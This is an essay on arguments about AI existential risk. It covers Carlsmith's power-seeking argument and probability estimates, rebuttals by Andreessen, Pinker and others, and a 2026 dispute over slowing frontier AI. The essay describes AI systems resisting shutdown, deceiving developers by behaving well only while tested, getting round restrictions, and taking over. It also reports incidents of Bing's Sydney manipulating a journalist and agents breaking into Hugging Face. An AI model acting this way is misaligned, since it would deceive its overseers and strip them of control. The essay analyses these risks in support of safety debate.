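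Omohundro thought that self-improvement would push nearly every powerful system towards behaving like the perfectly rational agent of economics. In his talk he imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and an AI that could edit itself would have a reason to remove such a flaw. But developers might still build systems whose preferences stay inconsistent, or that have few preferences about the world at all. Carlsmith does not rely on this part of the argument. He assumes only that some systems will make plans from a model of the world and will represent, about as well as people do, what more power would let them achieve.

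Philosophers have also asked what it means for survival to "promote" a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an answer to this, and examines whether the existing answers are adequate. One answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but such an action can still be worse than the alternatives. The robot gets more chess by disabling the switch than by doing nothing, but asking its owner for another hour might work better than either.

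If the thesis holds, an AI failure could differ from other accidents because the system could try to gain more power and resist correction. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to avoid the clean-up. A system that merely malfunctions can do only as much harm as its existing powers allow, and it won't resist when people step in.

### Why developers might use such systems anyway

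Carlsmith worries more about an extremely useful system that has passed its tests but would seek power in some situation its developers did not foresee than about a useless one that was obviously going to seize power. Hardly anyone would knowingly deploy the second kind.

He asks readers to imagine highly intelligent chimpanzees that would design vaccines and military strategies in return for the right rewards, but would take power for themselves if that got them more food and entertainment. In a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be very strong. A politician or company that refused their help would lose to one that accepted it. The chimpanzees would get more chances to take over as people gave them more work.

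Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who is sceptical of predictions of doom, told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. She compared the situation to that of bankers in the 2008 financial crisis.

Testing may help less than one would hope. A system with plans for after deployment does best by behaving well while its developers are watching, whatever its goals, so good test results would be weak evidence about its later behaviour. To deceive its developers in this way, a system must be able to tell what they are looking for and have goals that extend beyond the test. Carlsmith was unsure how common such systems would be, especially since developers would be on the lookout for them.

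Developers might also get most of the benefits from safer kinds of AI. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that developers would have no strong incentive to build systems that plan and understand power, mainly because many tasks may not need those abilities. A weak incentive looks less likely than it did in 2021, since companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

### Why people might fail to stop them

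When a machine goes wrong, people usually notice and repair it. Schneier quotes Rodney Brooks, who wrote that "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines" would come before any truly dangerous ones, and that merely grumpy or annoying machines would come before those. Schneier agrees that people will see new dangers coming.

Carlsmith also expects early failures in weaker systems, which he calls warning shots, and thinks people might well correct the problem in time. But a developer who trains away the visible misbehaviour may leave its cause in place. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will detect, so the number of visible failures could fall even if the systems' goals were no better. A less cautious company could also keep developing such systems, even if every cautious competitor understood the danger.

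He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. But people have refrained from cloning humans, and after several accidents countries such as the United States used much less nuclear power than they might have.

Older versions of the argument put more weight on an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that I. J. Good described in 1965. In those versions, an AI could improve so quickly that by the time anyone tried to switch it off, it could anticipate and defeat the attempt. Carlsmith thinks an intelligence explosion would leave less time for correction, but his argument doesn't depend on one, or on a single AI that dominates the world. Many competing AI systems could leave people with little say in what happens to them, just as chimpanzees have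 little say now even though no single human rules the world.

A misaligned AI system that sought power would still be far from getting it. It would face governments, companies and security software, some of which would also use AI, and it might need laboratories or factories that are hard to hide. Carlsmith thought that even if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would more likely than not keep them from taking over.

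### What the argument does not assume

None of these steps requires a robot body, consciousness or malice. A system with internet access could pay or persuade people to do physical work, or take control of machines that already run automatically. Planning means comparing possible actions by their expected results, and AlphaGo did that on a Go board without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. Carlsmith writes that even without malice, harming people could be useful to a system simply because they threatened its objectives or competed with it for resources. Marc Andreessen and the psychologist Steven Pinker, however, think people who argue this way are attributing human drives to machines.

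Only some of the steps require a highly capable system. The boat-racing system had the wrong goal although it could do nothing except play a video game. To resist an off-switch, a system must represent the switch and what it does, which AlphaGo could not do. The last step, in which a system defeats a determined effort to stop it, is the only one that clearly requires it to outperform the best people at something like hacking, strategy or persuasion. So researchers could find that a current system has bad goals even though it is too weak to take over.

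### When people misuse AI

In the other route that Swoboda and colleagues describe, someone who wants to kill people uses an AI that does what they ask. Biological and chemical weapons are the main concern. AI could give many more people access to expert knowledge, so small groups might be able to do harm that was previously beyond them. People could also cause a disaster by accident.

Deliberate misuse requires a malicious person but not a malicious AI, and a system far weaker than a superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A perfectly obedient AI would never turn on its users, but it would help a murderer if asked, so developers also have to control who can use a system and which requests it refuses. Carlsmith left misuse out of his estimate, so the total risk from AI should be higher than his figure.

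### Multiplying the probabilities

Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, so he could multiply the probabilities. The table compares his figures with those of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) who reviewed his report for the company Good Judgment in 2023.

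| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | His running product | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
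| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
| AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

His calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

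The argument that AI progress is too slow to fear mainly concerns timing. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the risk is 0.8% if powerful AI has a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, and 7.5% if the chance is 95%. Doubts about speed therefore can't bring the risk close to zero unless one is almost certain that the technology won't arrive by then, and Carlsmith thought that a timing figure below 10% would be "weirdly confident". Slow progress would also only postpone some of the danger until after 2070. The premises are connected, because if powerful AI arrives early, people will have had less time to learn how to make it safe. Anyone who raises the timing figure should therefore probably raise some of the others.

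The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to powerful AI being possible by 2070, to there being strong incentives to build it, and to it being hard to make safe. They gave lower probabilities to it then doing enormous damage and to people losing control for good, and their overall estimate was 1%. (Multiplying their figures in the table gives only 0.2%, probably because a group's typical answers to six questions need not multiply to its typical overall answer.) Changing only Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment, from 40% to their 5%, would lower his result to 0.6%, a bigger fall than cutting his timing figure to 10% would produce. An investor who wants to show that the risk is small might therefore do better to argue that people can stop a misbehaving AI than that AI is slow to improve.

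Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he was a little more optimistic about possible remedies, but that the difference was tiny compared with everyone's uncertainty.

Carlsmith gives the last premise a probability of 95%, but it is less obvious than that. Hans Moravec, who welcomed machines as humanity's heirs, would presumably have given it a much lower probability. Carlsmith himself thinks that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, but that people should choose this deliberately rather than have it forced on them.

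### Why a small probability can justify action

In one study, 89 superforecasters gave a much lower estimate for the worst outcome. They put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, and the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%, according to The Irish Times.

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 30 million lives. If a $100 billion safety programme cut that risk by a tenth, it would save about three million lives on average, at roughly $33,000 each. American regulators routinely value a life at over $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. People who also count the generations that would never be born get a vastly larger figure, but the argument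 doesn't depend on counting them.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth. Nobody knows how much most safety measures would help, and some could do harm. Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over forecasts of doom increases risk, because frightened people may hand power to those who don't deserve it in return for a promise of safety. If AI would improve medicine, as Mark Zuckerberg hoped, slowing it down could also lead to deaths, and a fair calculation has to include them.

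A more general objection is that this reasoning would justify almost any expense to prevent a large enough loss, however unlikely the loss is. By that reasoning, you should give ten dollars to a stranger who threatens to destroy the world otherwise, when you should probably keep your money. But the superforecasters' 0.38% is far higher than the chance that the stranger could carry out his threat, and people insure their homes against fires that are no more likely than that in any one year.

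Money and attention spent on preventing extinction can't go to other problems. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, in a passage Schneier quoted with approval, suggested that most signatories of the 2023 statement believed runaway AI was some way off and would require a significant scientific advance. If so, they argued, more urgent harms deserve more weight. This is a good reason for governments to limit what they spend on preventing extinction, but not a reason to spend nothing.

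### Guesswork, long chains and disagreement

Every number behind the 5.1% result is a personal judgement, as Carlsmith acknowledged, and he asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. When he tried low and high figures for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that he might be biased because most of the people he discussed the subject with were worried about it.

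Carlsmith defends using numbers on the grounds that a phrase like "significant risk" would be just as much of a guess and harder to dispute. With numbers, other people can find the step they reject, as the superforecasters did when they put disempowerment at 5%. That is a good reason to publish the figures, but it doesn't make them more reliable. Anyone who quotes the 5% without the range is claiming more precision than Carlsmith did.

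Critics object to Carlsmith's long chain of assumptions for opposite reasons. Sceptics find it far-fetched that six things should all turn out badly, and Carlsmith partly shared this doubt, writing that his picture seemed like "a very specific way things could go". Others think his method understates the danger. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and six premises at 90% each multiply to only 53%. They may also forget that each probability assumes the earlier premises have already come true. If AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, the world's defences must already have failed badly. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected that presenting the danger as one chain is misleading because things could go wrong in many separate ways.

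Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. To check whether the number of steps had distorted his answer, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he was already used to his longer version. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises helps identify disagreements, but is much less useful for settling how large the risk is.

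Véliz's more basic complaint is that all such forecasts tell us little about the world. "Predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", she writes in her book *Prophecy*, quoted in The Irish Times. In 2023 nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill most of humanity by 2200, eighty times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Part of that gap comes from the questions, since an event that kills most people by 2200 is more likely than one that kills everyone by 2100. But people also disagree when they answer the same question. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, some specialists still disagreed substantially with superforecasters about the chance of extinction after the two groups had debated it. Véliz is right that nobody should mistake these numbers for knowledge.

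Uncertainty about the risk doesn't make it low. If one engineer gives a bridge a 1% chance of collapsing and another gives it 30%, the sensible response is to inspect the bridge. Being clueless about AI in 2100 is a reason to doubt confident reassurances as much as confident alarm. Carlsmith points out that our actions often amount to bets about the future even when we make no explicit forecast. A government that refuses to guess and does nothing is still betting that the danger is small. Véliz also finds some guesses better than others, since she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

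She has written that "the future doesn't get predicted – it gets produced". Carlsmith could agree, because several of his premises are about what developers and governments will choose to do, and the risk would fall if they chose well.

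## The argument that software has no motive to kill

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson that AI breakthroughs made his jaw "drop to the floor" almost every day. He explained in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World* that he had just published an essay on AI because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and the demands for new laws alarmed him.

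Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. He argued that billions of years of evolution have prepared animals to fight for survival but AI has no such history, so it has no goals, doesn't want to kill anyone, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also called the fear unscientific because the people who hold it don't say what would prove them wrong.

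A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The claim about evolution is much stronger than the one about toasters.

### Goals without life

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote one widely read reply. He worried that people might fail to control something potentially more powerful than any human, which could happen whether or not it was alive.

A chess program has a goal in the sense that matters here, even though it is not alive and feels nothing. It compares possible moves by their results and changes course when it is blocked. If you stop its attack on one side of the board, for example, it looks for a win on the other. A toaster doesn't do this, and keeps heating even if the bread jams.

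In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, McKenzie similarly says that trees can have the goal of spreading their genes without being conscious or intelligent. He admits that this is a convenient, human way of describing what a system does. The system's behaviour would be no safer if Andreessen refused to use the word "goal" so loosely.

Saying that AI is only mathematics does not help the argument either. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects this reasoning, although he also thinks the fear of AI is misplaced. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) describes thinking as a kind of computation and motivation as "a kind of feedback and control", and concludes that a machine could in principle match or exceed the human mind. If he is right, software can have motives, and we have to ask which ones it will have.

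Andreessen is also inconsistent about what AI is. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor a few pages before he insists that AI is just code. Calling the tutor compassionate is reasonable if he means only that it will behave as a compassionate person would, but then people who worry about AI can talk about harmful goals in the same way.

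Still, the chess program's goal concerns only the board. It won't try to bribe the referee, because it has no information about referees. The example refutes the claim that software can't have goals, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have dangerous ones.

### Whether language models have stable goals

Training a language model to get a high score doesn't necessarily make a high score its goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, yet people use contraception. Training leaves a model with whatever habits produced good scores, and these might amount to one lasting goal, several competing goals, or none that lasts beyond a conversation.

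There is some reason to think AI models lack stable aims. The same model can play a cautious accountant in one conversation and a pirate in the next, and small changes in wording can alter what it tries to do. A system whose aims change this easily would have trouble carrying out a long plot against its owners.

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a post on a web forum, also argues that the classic case for catastrophe depends on a system pursuing one thing single-mindedly, and that language models have shown surprisingly little agency for their level of ability. The usual illustration is an AI system told to make paperclips, which turns everything into paperclips, including people. The post points out that a rational agent can value each extra paperclip less than the last, and would then prefer a varied world.

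A varied world might still have no place for people. A system that wanted moderate numbers of paperclips and staples would make both, and would have no more reason to spare people than one that wanted only paperclips. The post is right that rationality doesn't require an obsession, but a system would also have to value the right things to spare us.

A system with unstable goals can still be dangerous. An agent usually rereads its instructions at each step, so it can keep the same aim for as long as a task lasts, and a few hours may be enough to do serious damage. Customers also want agents that persist through long tasks, which gives companies a reason to make the agents' aims more stable. But a takeover would probably require much more than persistence at one task. Many copies of a system, or one system over a long period, would have to keep working towards something that people opposed.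 It is not known whether training produces goals like that, and this uncertainty is a better reason for calm than Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster.

### What evolution explains

Thompson put the opposing case to Andreessen by suggesting that chimpanzees may once have told each other not to worry about the cleverer humans, and that some chimpanzees now live in zoos. Andreessen replied that humans and chimpanzees both evolved through conflict, which left them "wired for combat". He said AI lacks an inherent drive for conquest because people build it as a tool, and "it has what we design into it".

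Pinker had made much the same argument more sharply eight years earlier. He wrote that stories of AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on one species of primate. Intelligence, he argued, is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, but the goal itself comes from elsewhere: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He found it telling that so few prophets of technology imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

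Some AI researchers agree that software has no motive to kill. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors.

This is a good argument against the malevolent machines of films. Intelligence doesn't imply that a system will enjoy power, and people who compare AI to a conquering tribe often assume that it does. But Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is nearly the same as Pinker's argument, and Bostrom concluded from it that we can't count on an intelligent system to want what we want.

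Pinker asked why a system would want to disable its safeguards. According to the instrumental convergence argument, it might do so because they interfere with its goals, whether or not it had inherited a desire for power. Pinker's argument therefore removes one reason to expect an AI system to seek power, but it doesn't address the possibility that power would help the system achieve other goals.

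Andreessen's claim that AI has only "what we design into it" is also flawed. Developers design the training process, but much of what a model learns comes from the examples and the scoring. If some training tasks are easier to complete by getting round a restriction, and the scoring doesn't penalise this, training can strengthen the habit of getting round restrictions, even if the model has never had to battle for survival.

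Language models also learn from text written by humans, who Andreessen says are wired for combat. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, tried to convince a journalist to leave his wife. It may have just been continuing the conversation in the style of stories it had learned from. When Thompson mentioned his own encounter with Sydney, Andreessen laughed and described a cartoon in which someone calmly tells a monster from outer space to write an email. That attitude is reasonable toward a chatbot, but an agent with access to an email account could send a real person an imitated threat that would be as frightening as a sincere one.

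Pinker also thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers would not build in safeguards, since they already do so for cars and table saws. He expected "plenty of time" for corrections because AI progress was "hype-defyingly slow", and he compared the danger to the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail at the start of 2000. But that bug did little damage partly because programmers spent years fixing it, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. If AI progress is fast, Pinker has much less reason to trust the safeguards, even if he is right about alpha males.

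### Whether a genius could want only paperclips

Andreessen told Thompson that the paperclip story contains a logical fallacy, because it requires a system clever enough to defeat every security measure, build its own energy supply and manipulate people, yet so stupid that its only goal is to make paperclips. Pinker, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, likewise calls such a system "artificially stupid" and says no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and give it power.

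Thompson immediately noticed that Andreessen was also separating intelligence from drives, since he expected AI to become more intelligent than people without acquiring a will of its own. Andreessen compared the orthogonality thesis to the Marxist theory of false consciousness, but the comparison doesn't explain why intelligence would give AI sensible goals without also giving it ambition.

As evidence, he said that anyone could have a moral argument with the language models of 2023, and that the models were "really good at moral reasoning". This refutes the worry that an advanced system will be unable to think about right and wrong, but not Bostrom's worry, because a system can understand morality without acting on it.

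A language model asked to help a paperclip factory will usually understand that it shouldn't flood the warehouse or poison the staff, even though nobody said so. Developers therefore no longer have to write down everything people care about, which King Midas failed to do when he made his wish. They still have to make a system act on that understanding when breaking a rule would get the task done faster.

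Pinker's definition of intelligence includes balancing several goals sensibly, so by his definition the paperclip machine isn't intelligent. Even if we accept this definition, the machine would be no easier to stop. He argues more convincingly that no sensible society would choose to build one, though Joseph Carlsmith worried more about useful systems whose bad goals nobody had noticed.

### Ownership and control

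Andreessen's phrase "owned by people, used by people, controlled by people" combines different kinds of facts. Ownership is a legal relationship, while control depends on whether the AI does what its owner intends. Patel answered that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down.

Chernobyl shows that an owned machine with no will of its own can cause a disaster. But it was an accident, and a reactor doesn't look for ways around the people trying to shut it down. Patel has explained how AI systems might gain control with the example of the East India Company, which played Indian provinces off against each other until it ruled them. In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, he worries that AI systems could do the same to us, and mentions the few hundred conquistadors who took over an empire of ten million people.

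Andreessen has a good answer to this argument, because the company's officers and the conquistadors were ambitious human beings. The history shows that a small group can take power by exploiting other people's divisions, but not that software would try to.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and co-founded Teknowledge, one of the first companies to sell expert systems. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he described the public fear as a belief that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity. He called this "complete and absolute nonsense" and said it shouldn't drive the public debate.

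This is a fair judgment of that story. A grudge about exploitation is very human, and explaining how an AI system could do harm doesn't require one. But for the same reason, Kaplan's description leaves out the more serious argument about conflicting goals.

He is more useful on what a system can do. He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says that AI agents are another matter. He wants people to focus on nearer problems such as cybersecurity and product liability, the law that makes companies pay when their products injure someone. A victim can claim compensation without proving that the product had a motive, so the law can deal with harmful software whatever we decide about its goals. It works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth and so has too little reason to avoid them.

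### When people supply the motive

Arguments about software's motives do not apply to people who use it to kill. Andreessen accepts that people can use AI to do bad things. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that a machine's danger lies in what people make of it.

In 2015 Pinker thought it improbable that a villain would release an army of robots to cause mass destruction. The villain would have to want pointless murder and also be brilliant with technology. He would then have to recruit a competent, loyal and perfectly secretive team, and avoid detection, betrayal and bad luck. Pinker thought there were more pressing things to worry about.

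This argument depends in large part on a murderer needing accomplices, who can foil the plot by talking, making a mistake or having second thoughts. AI agents that could do the work of skilled assistants would reduce the number of people a murderer had to trust, unless the agents refused to help. Pinker's other obstacles would remain, including the need for materials and the risk of getting caught.

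### Whether anyone can test the fear

Andreessen asks in his essay, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how people would recognise that they were entering a danger zone. He told Thompson that he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found extrapolations billions of years into the future, with nothing resembling engineering. He said that speculation is fun, but that nobody should base real-world decisions on it alone.

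He is right to ask, because nobody can test a prediction of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true, and the argument that "you can't prove it won't happen" would justify banning almost anything. His defenders can add that bombs and viruses do demonstrable harm, while nobody has ever seen a superintelligence.

Thompson then asked Andreessen what would count against his own view. Andreessen first asked whether today's systems were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the earth. Later he said he would change his mind if a system woke up and began doing devious things of its own accord, such as building its own chip factories, or hiring a hitman to kill him and leaving a trail of payments. He joked that a hostile young AI would have trouble getting started because Nvidia had run out of chips.

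To his credit, he accepts that evidence could settle the matter. But his tests would come back positive much too late to serve as a warning, because a system that can build chip factories or arrange a murder already has a good deal of power.

Earlier evidence is possible because the case for catastrophe consists of smaller claims about how AI systems behave. The table lists results that both sides could reasonably agree in advance to count as evidence.

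| What to test | Result that supports the worry | Result that supports the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can finish its task only by breaking a restriction | It breaks the restriction without any instruction to do so | It stops and reports the problem, even when breaking the restriction would be easy |
| Researchers reword the task or start a new conversation | The system pursues the same unwanted aim each time | The aim disappears or changes with the wording |
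| The system has reason to think nobody is watching | It behaves worse | It behaves the same |
| Developers train away one kind of misbehaviour | It returns in situations that the training did not cover | It stays away in new situations too |
| Developers release a more capable model | Serious misbehaviour becomes more common or harder to detect | It becomes rarer, even under closer inspection |

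None of these results would prove that a catastrophe will or won't happen, because a reckless agent might be too weak to do much harm and a well-behaved one might have a more dangerous successor. But each result should change an honest person's estimate of the risk. For instance, the results are evidence about how hard it is to build a useful system that won't seek power, which is one of the factors in Carlsmith's calculation.

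The charge is fair against people who treat misbehaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of deception. If both outcomes confirm a theory, neither is evidence for it. The suspicion of deception can be tested only if it leads to distinct predictions, such as worse behaviour when a system believes it is unobserved. Sceptics can make the same mistake by putting every bad result down to a bug or a careless instruction, and a bug that makes an agent ignore its owner is one of the things people are worried about.

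Andreessen's own forecasts do no better by his standard. He gives no date by which every child will have an infinitely patient tutor, and no result that would show AI won't save the world. Thompson told him that he seemed cautious about sweeping change only when the change was bad. Andreessen replied that he expected benefits to arrive a step at a time, with engineers testing each system, finding its risks and working out how to contain them. The method is sensible, and most people who worry about AI would like to see it followed. But it works only if engineers find the dangerous faults while they are still small enough to correct, and Andreessen gives little reason to be sure of that beyond the success of earlier technologies.

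### From slow progress to thousands of bots

In 2015 Andreessen joked about the sudden alarm over a field that people had just been calling a disappointment. In May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the programmer of the future would oversee "an org chart of bots" numbering in the thousands. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he said that a designer gets annoyed if you ask for changes and then decide you preferred the old version, but a bot apologises and tries again. He added that a bot never gets drunk or sick and "never files HR complaints". He expected the practice to spread from programming to writing, medicine and law, and said that some programmers already produced five to twenty times as much code per hour.

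Someone who believes this can't also say that AI is too feeble to worry about. Between the two dates, the main reason for dismissing the danger shifted from what AI could do to what it would want. That shift isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the technology changed enormously and people should change their reasons when the facts change. It is a little suspicious when the conclusion stays the same, but we still have to judge the new reason on its merits.

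Andreessen could also say that his basic premise never changed. At Opticon in 2015, he said that tools mainly magnify our abilities. According to the summary published with Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he still sees AI more as an addition to human thinking than a replacement for it. He had also never committed to a prediction that progress would be slow.

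Marc Andreessen thinks that utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", because the world is messy and contains eight billion people, according to a16z's summary *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). The same summary lists self-improvement among the recent breakthroughs in AI. He now claims that society will change slowly even if the technology doesn't, which is the closest he comes to explaining how his old scepticism fits with his new enthusiasm.

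The claim is plausible for jobs, because hospitals and courts take years to adopt new tools, and their staff, customers and regulators can slow adoption further. It is less reassuring about a misbehaving agent, which needs access to computers that are already online rather than adoption by eight billion people.

Better AI also makes Andreessen's other claims more important. With thousands of capable agents at work, much depends on whether software can have bad goals and whether its owners fully control it. The apologetic bot is decent evidence that these systems don't resent their bosses, but a bot that apologises can still have done the job in a way its boss would have forbidden.

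Someone also has to notice problems. A programmer who spends an eight-hour day checking 1,000 bots has about 29 seconds for each. In practice she would have to let other bots do most of the checking, and her control would depend on how reliable those bots were.

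## The argument that the warnings serve those who issue them

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving AI, and that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by 2030. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

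Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that the company's staff really believe this. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Some reports gave his deadline as 2030, but that was Coxon's. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

These statements are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are right. Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they feared advanced AI, so senior staff unsurprisingly share the fear. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, criticised Coxon for giving no proof or specific examples. The criticism is fair, because Coxon had accused two companies of recklessness and readers had no way to check.

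On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
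2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He had seen little point in pausing in 2023, because studying the weak models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

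Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. The heads of several leading labs were now asking for limits on their own product, and some investors thought they were doing so for money.

### Burry's four reasons

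Michael Burry made his name by betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. He is a hedge fund manager, not a venture capitalist, and he often makes money when prices fall. On 13 September he wrote on X that it was "self-serving" for the heads of AI companies to talk of slowing down. Mark (2026), in *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger*, reproduced his four reasons:

1. Language models are not AI and will not become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down.
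2. Competitors are catching up fast, and a slowdown benefits the leaders.
3. Companies that are about to sell shares to the public need hype, and "we are so awesome it could become dangerous" is hype.
4. The companies' growth is slowing anyway, and a deliberate slowdown provides cover.

Only the claim about language models bears on whether AI is dangerous. According to Dnews' Greek report *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;*, Burry expanded on it in his newsletter, writing that these models will never truly reason and that there is therefore nothing to fear for now. Like the argument from slow progress, this wrongly assumes that AI must be generally intelligent to do harm.

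A slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage if every company had to stop at its present level, but restricting only the most advanced models would let other companies catch up. Amodei has said that he prefers the second kind of rule, and that it would hurt the business of frontier labs, including his own.

But even a rule of the second kind could save the leaders money. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and much of the spending is worthwhile only because rivals are spending too. If the companies all agree to spend less, each can keep more of its revenue, which is why competition law usually forbids such agreements. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, has argued against letting large AI companies coordinate in ways that keep out cheaper competitors.

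The companies' positions only partly fit Burry's theory that leaders will want a slowdown and challengers will resist it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes as dominating the frontier, both favoured a slowdown, and Zuckerberg's Meta, which was trailing, opposed it. But Musk supported Amodei even though his company, xAI, was also behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, offered a version of Burry's theory in which the United States wanted the slowdown to keep its monopoly on advanced AI. Donald Trump presumably would have liked such a monopoly, but he rejected the slowdown.

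Warnings can also serve as hype, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to be dangerous is calling it powerful. Anthropic's timing also looks suspicious, since it had confidentially filed a draft of its share offering with American regulators on 1 June, according to Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’* (2026). The argument fits OpenAI less well, because a company doesn't usually advertise its shares and then decline to sell them. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because the work on safety made this an "ill-advised moment".

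Burry would reply that OpenAI was hiding weak growth. That explanation can be checked, at least roughly, for Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Revenue therefore grew about fivefold in the first five months or so of the year, and by another 38% over the summer. That is a slowdown in percentage terms, as Burry said, but few companies would feel they had to hide it by warning about the end of the world.

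Amodei and his colleagues had also been warning about AI for years before they had any shares to sell. They probably did not invent the fear for the share offering, though they may have chosen a convenient moment to repeat it.

### Regulatory capture

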